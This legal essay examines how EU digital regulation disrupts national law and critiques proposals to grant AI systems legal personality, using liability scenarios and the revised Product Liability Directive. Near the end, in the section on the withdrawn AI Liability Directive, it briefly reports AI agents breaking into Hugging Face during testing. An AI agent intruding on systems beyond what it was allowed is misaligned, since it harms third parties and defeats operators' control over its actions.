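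Brownsword thinks that technology is moving law from coherentism towards instrumentalism. He was discussing change within a single legal system, but Papakonstantinou and De Hert apply the contrast to two, assuming that national law developed under coherentism and that EU technology law is instrumentalist. Brutality occurs when the EU damages the consistency of national law in pursuit of a policy goal.

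That assumption is too simple, because most of Brownsword's examples of instrumentalism are national. From the middle of the nineteenth century, English and American courts convicted people of offences such as selling adulterated food without proof that they intended any wrong. After the first birth by in vitro fertilisation, the United Kingdom eventually passed a statute specifically for the technique. National legal systems were mixing the two approaches long before the EU began to regulate technology.

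The authors accept some brutality as a "necessary evil". They suspect that coherence matters less when technology changes quickly, and they think Europe needs speed if it wants to lead the world in regulating technology. But they say an EU law must not break the basics of a member state's legal system, because the damage and resentment would outweigh the gains. They don't say how to recognise those basics or name any law that has broken them.

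As a safeguard, they propose adding the words "in particular in view of Article 4 para. 2" to Article 11(3) of the Treaty on European Union, which requires the Commission to consult widely so that the Union's actions are "coherent and transparent". Article 4(2) obliges the EU to respect its members' national identities, including their basic political and constitutional structures. Alternatively, the EU could write a similar principle into the digital laws.

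The treaty amendment would probably change little. Article 4(2) already binds the EU, and Article 11(3) only covers how the Commission consults. Article 11(3) also refers to the coherence of the EU's own actions, whereas the authors worry about the coherence of national law. A clause in each digital law would be easier to adopt, and courts could use it when interpreting that law.

### A newly confident legislator

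Papakonstantinou and De Hert read their three observations as signs that the EU legislator has gained confidence. It gives laws popular names to reach Europeans directly rather than through their national parliaments. It copies the GDPR because it trusts the model, and it imposes new rules on national systems because it is ready to accept the disruption. The EU, which used to follow the member states in this field, now leads them. They expected this to continue because they saw the same traits in the drafts of the AI Act and the Data Act.

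This reading is open to doubt because it infers an attitude from the text of laws. Copying, for instance, can just as well be a sign of caution. In a chapter title of their own 2024 book, Papakonstantinou and De Hert ask whether the GDPR's success has "dulled the EU legislator's imagination". The mood in Brussels has also changed since they wrote. The Commission has been simplifying its digital laws, and *European AI FOMO*, a January 2026 post on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, attributes this to a fear of missing out on AI.

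### Counting the national laws affected

In *The Decentralisation of EU Digital Regulation* (2026), Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello tried to measure the disruption by tracing how all 27 member states had implemented four EU regulations: the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act, the AI Act and the 2019 Platform-to-Business Regulation, which protects firms that sell through online platforms. They counted the national laws that each regulation had affected or amended, and checked whether the regulations had changed each country's legal concepts. They last updated their mapping in March 2026.

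Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello report that the four regulations affected at least five national laws in every member state, with the most in Germany, France and the Czech Republic. The Digital Services Act alone affected more than thirty German instruments, including the Telecommunications Act and the Food and Feed Code. The Digital Markets Act, which the Commission enforces itself, caused fewer changes, and the AI Act has caused few so far. The effect on legal concepts was modest, as countries mostly added new ones and left their existing ones alone. They conclude that EU law brutality is real but uneven.

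The annex to their study shows how uneven it is. These are the numbers of national laws it lists for seven of the states:

| State | Digital Markets Act | Digital Services Act | AI Act | Platform-to-Business Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| France | 17 | 16 | 0 | 15 |
| Czech Republic | 2 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Greece | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Italy | 1 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Denmark | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
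| Croatia | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These lists do not support the minimum of five, since Denmark has two entries and Croatia one. Some laws are evidently missing. The annex lists no German law affected by the Digital Markets Act, although the title of the German statute it cites describes it as an amendment to the country's competition law. Other totals are too high. The fifteen Czech entries for the Digital Services Act come from a bill that was still pending. The French entries for the Platform-to-Business Regulation include three texts on the veterinary profession, because France implemented the regulation through a statute that also adapted many unrelated economic rules to EU law.

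Even a perfect count of amendments to national laws would give a major reform the same weight as a corrected cross-reference. It also would not show that the EU had disregarded national law, since even a carefully designed regulation can require many amendments. The study has no comparison group either. A directive obliges every state to legislate, so four directives might have changed just as many national laws.

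### Disruption where national law was already dense

The count is rough, but it casts doubt on the claim that member states have little digital law of their own. If that were true, there would be few national laws to amend. Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello argue that the countries with high totals already had dense rules on digital services, so the EU's rules displaced or adjusted more national rules there. They do not measure density separately, and they conclude that political priorities and institutional capacity also matter.

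Some of the entries support their explanation. For example, the 35 German instruments include the Network Enforcement Act of 2017, which required large social networks to remove illegal content years before the Digital Services Act existed. In this case a national rule and an EU rule regulated the same subject, so the primacy of EU law was relevant after all.

The authors' claim of a legal void holds in a narrower form. Member states mostly added new concepts and kept the old ones, which suggests that they had few equivalents of their own. But they already had extensive law on related subjects, namely telecommunications, consumers, young people and criminal procedure, and most of the disruption occurred there. Belgium fits this narrower claim better than the original, because the GDPR conflicted with its established way of enforcing data protection. The authors themselves pointed out that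 national laws already define "data", which is hard to reconcile with a void.

If brutality comes from conflicts with existing law, the EU can foresee much of it by checking which national laws a draft would affect. Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello similarly recommend that lawmakers consider the diversity of national systems while drafting, which requires no change to the treaties.

National systems also change more slowly than the argument implies, and often in ways the states choose themselves. The Commission opened infringement proceedings against thirteen member states over the Digital Services Act and took five of them to the Court of Justice in May 2025. States most often chose their existing telecommunications regulator as the main authority for that Act, and only two chose a specialised digital body. For the AI Act, Ireland gave supervisory tasks to bodies including its central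 bank and its data protection authority. Spain created a new AI agency, but it did so by a 2023 decree, before the EU had adopted the Act.

It is too early to judge how the AI Act affects national law. Only seven member states had adopted legislation for it by March 2026. The postponed rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Some states are also late. Denmark passed a supplementary law in May 2025, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August 2026 that the country had still not designated its national supervisor.

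### Italy's AI law

Italy's AI law is a test case for the claim that an EU regulation leaves no room for national choices. Law 132/2025, which Italy's parliament passed in September 2025, was the first comprehensive national AI law to accompany the AI Act. The European Commission and other bodies gave opinions on the bill, according to A&O Shearman's *Law No. 132 of September 23, 2025*. The law has rules for health care, employment, the professions, the courts and criminal law, and it names the existing digital administration and cybersecurity agencies as the national AI authorities.

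In *Italy's Constitutional Gamble* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Matteo Paolanti argues that the AI Act leaves states considerable discretion over national security, particular sectors and the design of institutions. He calls the result "harmonized fragmentation", because the same EU law can hide large national differences. He worries that 27 countries will adapt the Act too freely, which is almost the reverse of Papakonstantinou and De Hert's concern.

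It is less clear how much freedom Italy has used. Technology's Legal Edge's *Italy passes its own law on artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the law's 28 articles as complementary provisions that add no new obligations under the AI Act. On that view, Italy decided who enforces the Act and added provisions around it, but left the duties of companies that build and use AI systems as the EU wrote them. The authors' claim about rigidity would then hold for those duties, but not for enforcement or the complementary provisions.

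Other countries are using the same freedom. Schrepel (2026), in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and found that more than half of them apply the AI Act, while the rest serve other purposes. *Patchwork Policing*, a December 2025 post on Verfassungsblog, describes how two German states changed their police laws to allow or expand the use of data analysis software from the American company Palantir, while France and Luxembourg gave priority to authorising AI video analysis in public places. The EU leads in this field, as Papakonstantinou and De Hert say, but member states also make their own laws.

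One Italian provision, Article 3(4), may do more than fill gaps. It prohibits uses of AI that harm democratic institutions or expose free public debate to unlawful interference. Paolanti considers this a constitutional innovation because the AI Act concentrates on individual rights and the market, but also asks who would decide when an AI system has harmed a debate. If Italy enforced the ban against a system that the AI Act permits, a court might have to decide whether the Act allows the ban. That would be a dispute about the primacy of EU law, a principle that Papakonstantinou and De Hert thought played little part in digital law.

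## The case for giving AI systems legal personality

Papakonstantinou and De Hert wanted a different kind of AI law from the one the EU adopted. In 2018, three years before the Commission drafted the AI Act, they proposed giving some software legal personality. The European Parliament had raised a similar idea in February 2017, when it asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing the damage they cause, but by 2020 it no longer supported the idea.

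### The digital person

Lawyers divide persons into natural persons, who are human beings, and legal persons, such as companies and associations. Papakonstantinou and De Hert (2018), in *Structuring modern life running on software*, wanted to add a third category, the *digital person*. They argue that software has outgrown intellectual property law, which treats a program as something that somebody owns, and has taken on an artificial life of its own. They don't mind that this life is imaginary, because companies are imaginary persons too. Lawmakers created companies merely to help people make a profit, using a *legal fiction*, a rule that treats something untrue as true for legal purposes. Since software now earns large profits and does much else, they think it has a stronger claim to legal personality than companies had.

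They argued that the time had come to give AI systems legal personality, citing Saudi Arabia's grant of nationality to a robot, a robot fight in Japan and Bill Gates's suggestion that robots should pay taxes. None of these shows a gap in the law. A government could tax robots by charging their owners, for example. The comparison with companies also leaves out that legal personality lets people pool money, own property together and sign contracts in one name. A program does not obviously need any of this, so the case depends on what humans would gain.

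The article's title limits the proposal to "some" computer programs. In *Should we grant Tax Numbers to Robots?*, slides for a webinar at the University of Patras, Papakonstantinou (2021) described how a program would qualify. A government would give it a unique number, such as a tax number, and the right to exist and make transactions. Any human willing to complete the paperwork could "create" and "own" a digital person, so programs would qualify through their owners' applications rather than a test of intelligence. He wanted to strengthen individuals because, in his view, corporations have taken over both company law and intellectual property law.

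The digital person looks much like a one-person company. In *A conceptual framework for legal personality and its application to AI*, Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor (2021) point out that people can already set up a limited company that acts through an AI system. They add that a separate company for each system could be costly and inefficient once such systems are common. The digital person might therefore be little more than a cheaper company for someone who wants software to trade on their behalf.

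### Hondius's criteria for new law

Papakonstantinou and De Hert make the fuller argument in their November 2020 blog post, a response to three resolutions that the Parliament had adopted the month before, on the ethics of AI, liability for damage and intellectual property. They say that all three refuse personality to AI, but they quote a refusal only from the resolutions on liability and intellectual property, and in their conclusion they count only two.

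They rely on Frits Hondius, a pioneer of European data protection law, who in 1980 compared how different fields of law had responded to computers. Contract liability applied as it stood. Intellectual property law needed some reform to cover software, and data protection needed an entirely new body of law. Hondius gave three criteria for when a problem needs new law:

1. The problem falls outside every branch of law, or under several branches that together leave part of it unresolved.
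2. It is important, affects broad sections of society and is likely to last.
3. The new law results in basic principles that the country's constitutional and legal system sanctions.

The authors use the Parliament's words to show that AI meets all three. The ethics resolution lists branches of law, from consumer protection to product safety, that may no longer be adequate for AI, and describes effects across business, transport and health. It also calls for a framework that reflects the principles of the EU treaties. Yet the Parliament wanted to amend existing law, an approach the authors dismiss as "ad hoc patches".

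They also argue from history. More than 130 countries have adopted data protection laws, whereas the decision to fit software into existing intellectual property law led to a long dispute over software patents. In the interview with Boye, Papakonstantinou said that lawmakers should have written a new law for software at the start, and that Europe was about to repeat the mistake with AI.

But Hondius's criteria are for deciding when to write a new law, not what to put in it. Data protection law, his own example, created rights, duties and authorities but no new kind of person. The AI Act is also a new law on a problem that crosses several fields, so it could meet the same criteria. A further argument is needed to show that new law for AI should include legal personality.

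In *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, the legal philosopher Mocanu (2022) takes up the Hondius argument and applies its criteria to the legal status of AI systems, which she thinks arguably meets all three. She has doubts about the requirement that the existing legal system sanction the new principles, because a real innovation changes that system.

### The Parliament's reasons for refusing

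On liability, the Parliament reasoned that harm from an AI system nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with it, so the system need not be a legal person. But it admitted that AI's opacity could make it impossible to trace the harm to a particular human decision. Papakonstantinou and De Hert think this admission supports the case for legal personality. The injured person faces a chain of developers, deployers and users in several countries, and would need expensive lawyers and engineers to find out which was responsible. A single legal entity would make it easier to hold someone liable.

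This argument treats finding out what went wrong inside a chain of companies and naming a defendant as one problem. The first is hard, but the law can name a defendant without solving it. Under *strict liability*, the defendant must pay even if nobody proves fault. According to Mocanu, the Parliament proposed strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI systems and a presumption of fault for the operators of other systems.

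The liability resolution also declared that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience". The authors reply that if the Parliament meant that personality requires a conscience, it was wrong, because companies have legal personality without one. They add that humans would run AI systems just as they run companies. This reply is sound, and Schollaert's *AI and Legal Personality in Private Law* likewise finds no reason in principle against AI personality, since legislators can confer it on any entity they choose.

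However, the reply makes it irrelevant whether software has a life of its own, as was claimed in 2018, and leaves only the practical benefits as reasons for legal personality. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, calls such benefits instrumental reasons and contrasts them with inherent ones, such as moral worth. He concludes that neither kind is yet enough to justify giving AI systems legal personality.

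The intellectual property resolution warned that legal personality for AI would weaken the incentives for human creators. The authors call this protectionism and predict that it will fail, as it did for Europe's former telephone monopolies. The analogy is weak because a telephone monopoly keeps competitors out of a market, while copyright rewards people for making new work, a reward software doesn't need. Lawmakers can also decide who owns an AI-generated picture, or that nobody does, without making the software a legal person.

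### Flexibility

The authors' main positive argument is that legal personality is flexible, because tax, employment, criminal and other fields of law could each decide how to treat digital persons, as they did with companies.

Legal personality can vary widely. Novelli and colleagues describe it as a bundle of rights and duties. In the thinnest sense, an entity is a person in law if at least one rule gives it a right or a duty. Humans hold the largest bundle, while companies hold mainly economic rights and cannot marry, for example. A digital person could have a smaller bundle than a company. Lawmakers might let a trading program own money and be sued over its contracts, but give it no other rights.

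Mocanu discusses a German version of this, called *partial legal capacity*. It already covers companies still being formed, which can do some of the things a finished company can. Lawmakers who use it start by giving an AI system no powers and add each one as they find a reason for it, so they don't need to explain why the system lacks constitutional rights. Schollaert also thinks AI systems could have a bundle of their own. He thinks personality is worth considering for civil liability, though it wouldn't solve every problem.

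On these accounts, a robot could have legal personality without being treated like a human, despite the objection that it would have to be. The label "digital person" also decides little by itself. Novelli and colleagues expect disagreement because AI systems differ in risk and autonomy, personality means different things in different branches of law, and each country has its own rules. Lawmakers would have to address these differences before anyone could know what a digital person may do. They can also write special tax or employment rules for AI without making it a person.

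The EU might not have the power to create digital persons. According to Novelli and colleagues, the member states decide who counts as a person in their national law. If the EU imposed a new kind of person on 27 legal systems, it would be doing what Papakonstantinou and De Hert elsewhere criticise as brutality.

### One local entity to sue

The other advantage the authors claim is *proximity*, meaning that everyone affected by an AI system would deal with one identifiable local entity. Papakonstantinou told Boye that someone harmed by AI today cannot tell whom to blame, because responsibility cannot be traced through the cloud and international business models. A digital person would be registered in the national legal system and answerable there.

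The digital person would be local because of its registration, not its legal personality. A company is a legal person, yet it can be based on the other side of the world. Lawmakers can also require a local contact without creating a new kind of legal person, as the AI Act does with its compulsory EU representatives.

The victim also needs a defendant who can pay. Suppose a digital person has €5,000 in its account and no insurance, and a court awards €200,000 against it. Unless someone else is also liable, the victim recovers at most €5,000. The International Tin Council, an organisation of governments with its own legal personality, ran out of money in 1985. Its creditors could not recover its debts from the member governments in the English courts because their contracts were with the Council. According to Mocanu, this need for assets was the main reason electronic personality came to seem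 impractical in the EU.

A business might also deliberately give its riskiest work to a digital person with few assets, to protect its own money. Artificial Lawyer's *Should AI Be Granted ‘Legal Personality’?* (2025) asks whether a law firm could similarly blame a faulty contract on its AI system. Papakonstantinou said in the Danish interview that the people behind a digital person could still be held responsible, as with a company. But a company's owners normally risk only what they invested, and courts rarely hold them liable for more.

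In their 2020 post, Papakonstantinou and De Hert accept part of this objection. They concede that people could use legal personality to escape liability, perhaps with self-driving cars or in military operations, and that lawmakers should perhaps rule it out in such cases. This is a large concession, since self-driving cars are among the AI systems most likely to injure someone. They also expect a period of legal uncertainty and think robots would need different rules from pure software. They therefore suggest trying the idea in a regulatory sandbox first. A trial could test whether registration and insurance work, but it would probably not include the rare, very expensive accident that matters most.

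Compulsory insurance would remove much of the danger, as would a rule that also keeps the people behind the system liable. A recent law article, *Digital Person as Legal Fiction Under the AI Act, GDPR, and eIDAS*, moves in this direction. It rejects AI as an autonomous legal subject because that would displace responsibility, but proposes a "limited electronic legal person" as a transparent vehicle for liability. Even this vehicle may be unnecessary, because a lawmaker could simply require the operator to insure the robot.

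### A care robot injures its user

Suppose a home-care robot drops an elderly woman in Greece while lifting her out of bed, and she breaks her hip. An American company developed the AI model, a German company assembled the robot, and a Greek company runs the care service. Papakonstantinou and De Hert worry about international chains like this one.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) revises the EU's product liability rules for products first marketed from 9 December 2026, a date the EU corrected by one day in May 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. The new rules make clear that software is a product. According to the recitals to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer, even if it supplies the system through the cloud.

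If the robot was defective, the woman can claim against the German company, even if the fault lay in the American model it built in. She can also claim against the American developer if its model caused the defect. Each company is liable for the whole amount, so she can claim everything from the German company and leave it to recover the American developer's share. The Greek company is liable under the directive only in certain cases, such as if it substantially modified the robot or supplies a digital service the robot needs to function. Otherwise, to claim against the Greek company, she would have to rely on Greek contract or negligence law, which the directive leaves in place.

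She must prove the defect, her injury and the causal link, but not that anyone was at fault. A court can order the companies to disclose evidence, and presumes a defect if they don't or if the robot obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect is likely. The companies can rebut these presumptions.

| | Digital person | Revised Product Liability Directive |
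|---|---|---|
| Whom she can sue | The robot, registered in Greece | The German company, the American developer and in some cases the Greek company |
| What she must prove | Whatever Greek law on digital persons required | Defect, injury and causal link, but not fault |
| What she can claim | Whatever that law allowed | Medical costs, lost income and damaged belongings; pain and suffering if Greek law compensates it |
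| Who pays | The robot, from its assets or insurance | The companies |

The directive gives her several defendants, at least one of them in the EU, without the need for a new kind of legal person. It also forbids national law from limiting the companies' liability to her. Greece could therefore add the robot as a defendant but could not let the companies use it to avoid liability. Greece would also have to make clear that a robot with legal personality is still a product, because the directive covers only harm that defective products cause.

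The digital person could help most if the robot had no defect. Novelli and colleagues point out that a sound and carefully used AI system can still make a harmful mistake, because it learns from statistical models. The woman might then get nothing under the directive. She might also get nothing if the companies proved that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes that defence. An insured digital person that paid for every injury would compensate her in both cases, but so would the Greek company if it were strictly liable and had to carry insurance.

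### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on someone's fault, such as a claim that the Greek company used the robot carelessly. The directive was meant to make fault and its consequences easier to prove. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

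The Parliament took up the subject again in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. That reply is incomplete, because authorities can fine companies under the Act but victims cannot use it to claim compensation.

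Recent accidents with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, have renewed interest in legal personality for AI. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), a podcast on the debate, discusses who should pay when an agent causes harm during testing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face would get no help from the Product Liability Directive, which compensates only human beings. Giving the agents legal personality would not help much either, because Hugging Face knows which company ran them, and an experimental agent would be unlikely to have had a tax number and money of its own.

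The EU has kept to the Parliament's 2020 position. The Commission never took up the 2017 suggestion of electronic personhood, and the 2024 directive places liability on natural and legal persons. Even those who want new liability rules want them to apply to AI companies.

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, was more open to the idea in a discussion paper of July 2025. According to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, the Commission doubted that any AI system was yet advanced enough for legal personality, but expected lawmakers to consider the option increasingly if the technology kept improving. Under Papakonstantinou and De Hert's approach, the decision would not depend on how advanced the system is, so a simple program could qualify today, just as a company can be a legal person without any intelligence.
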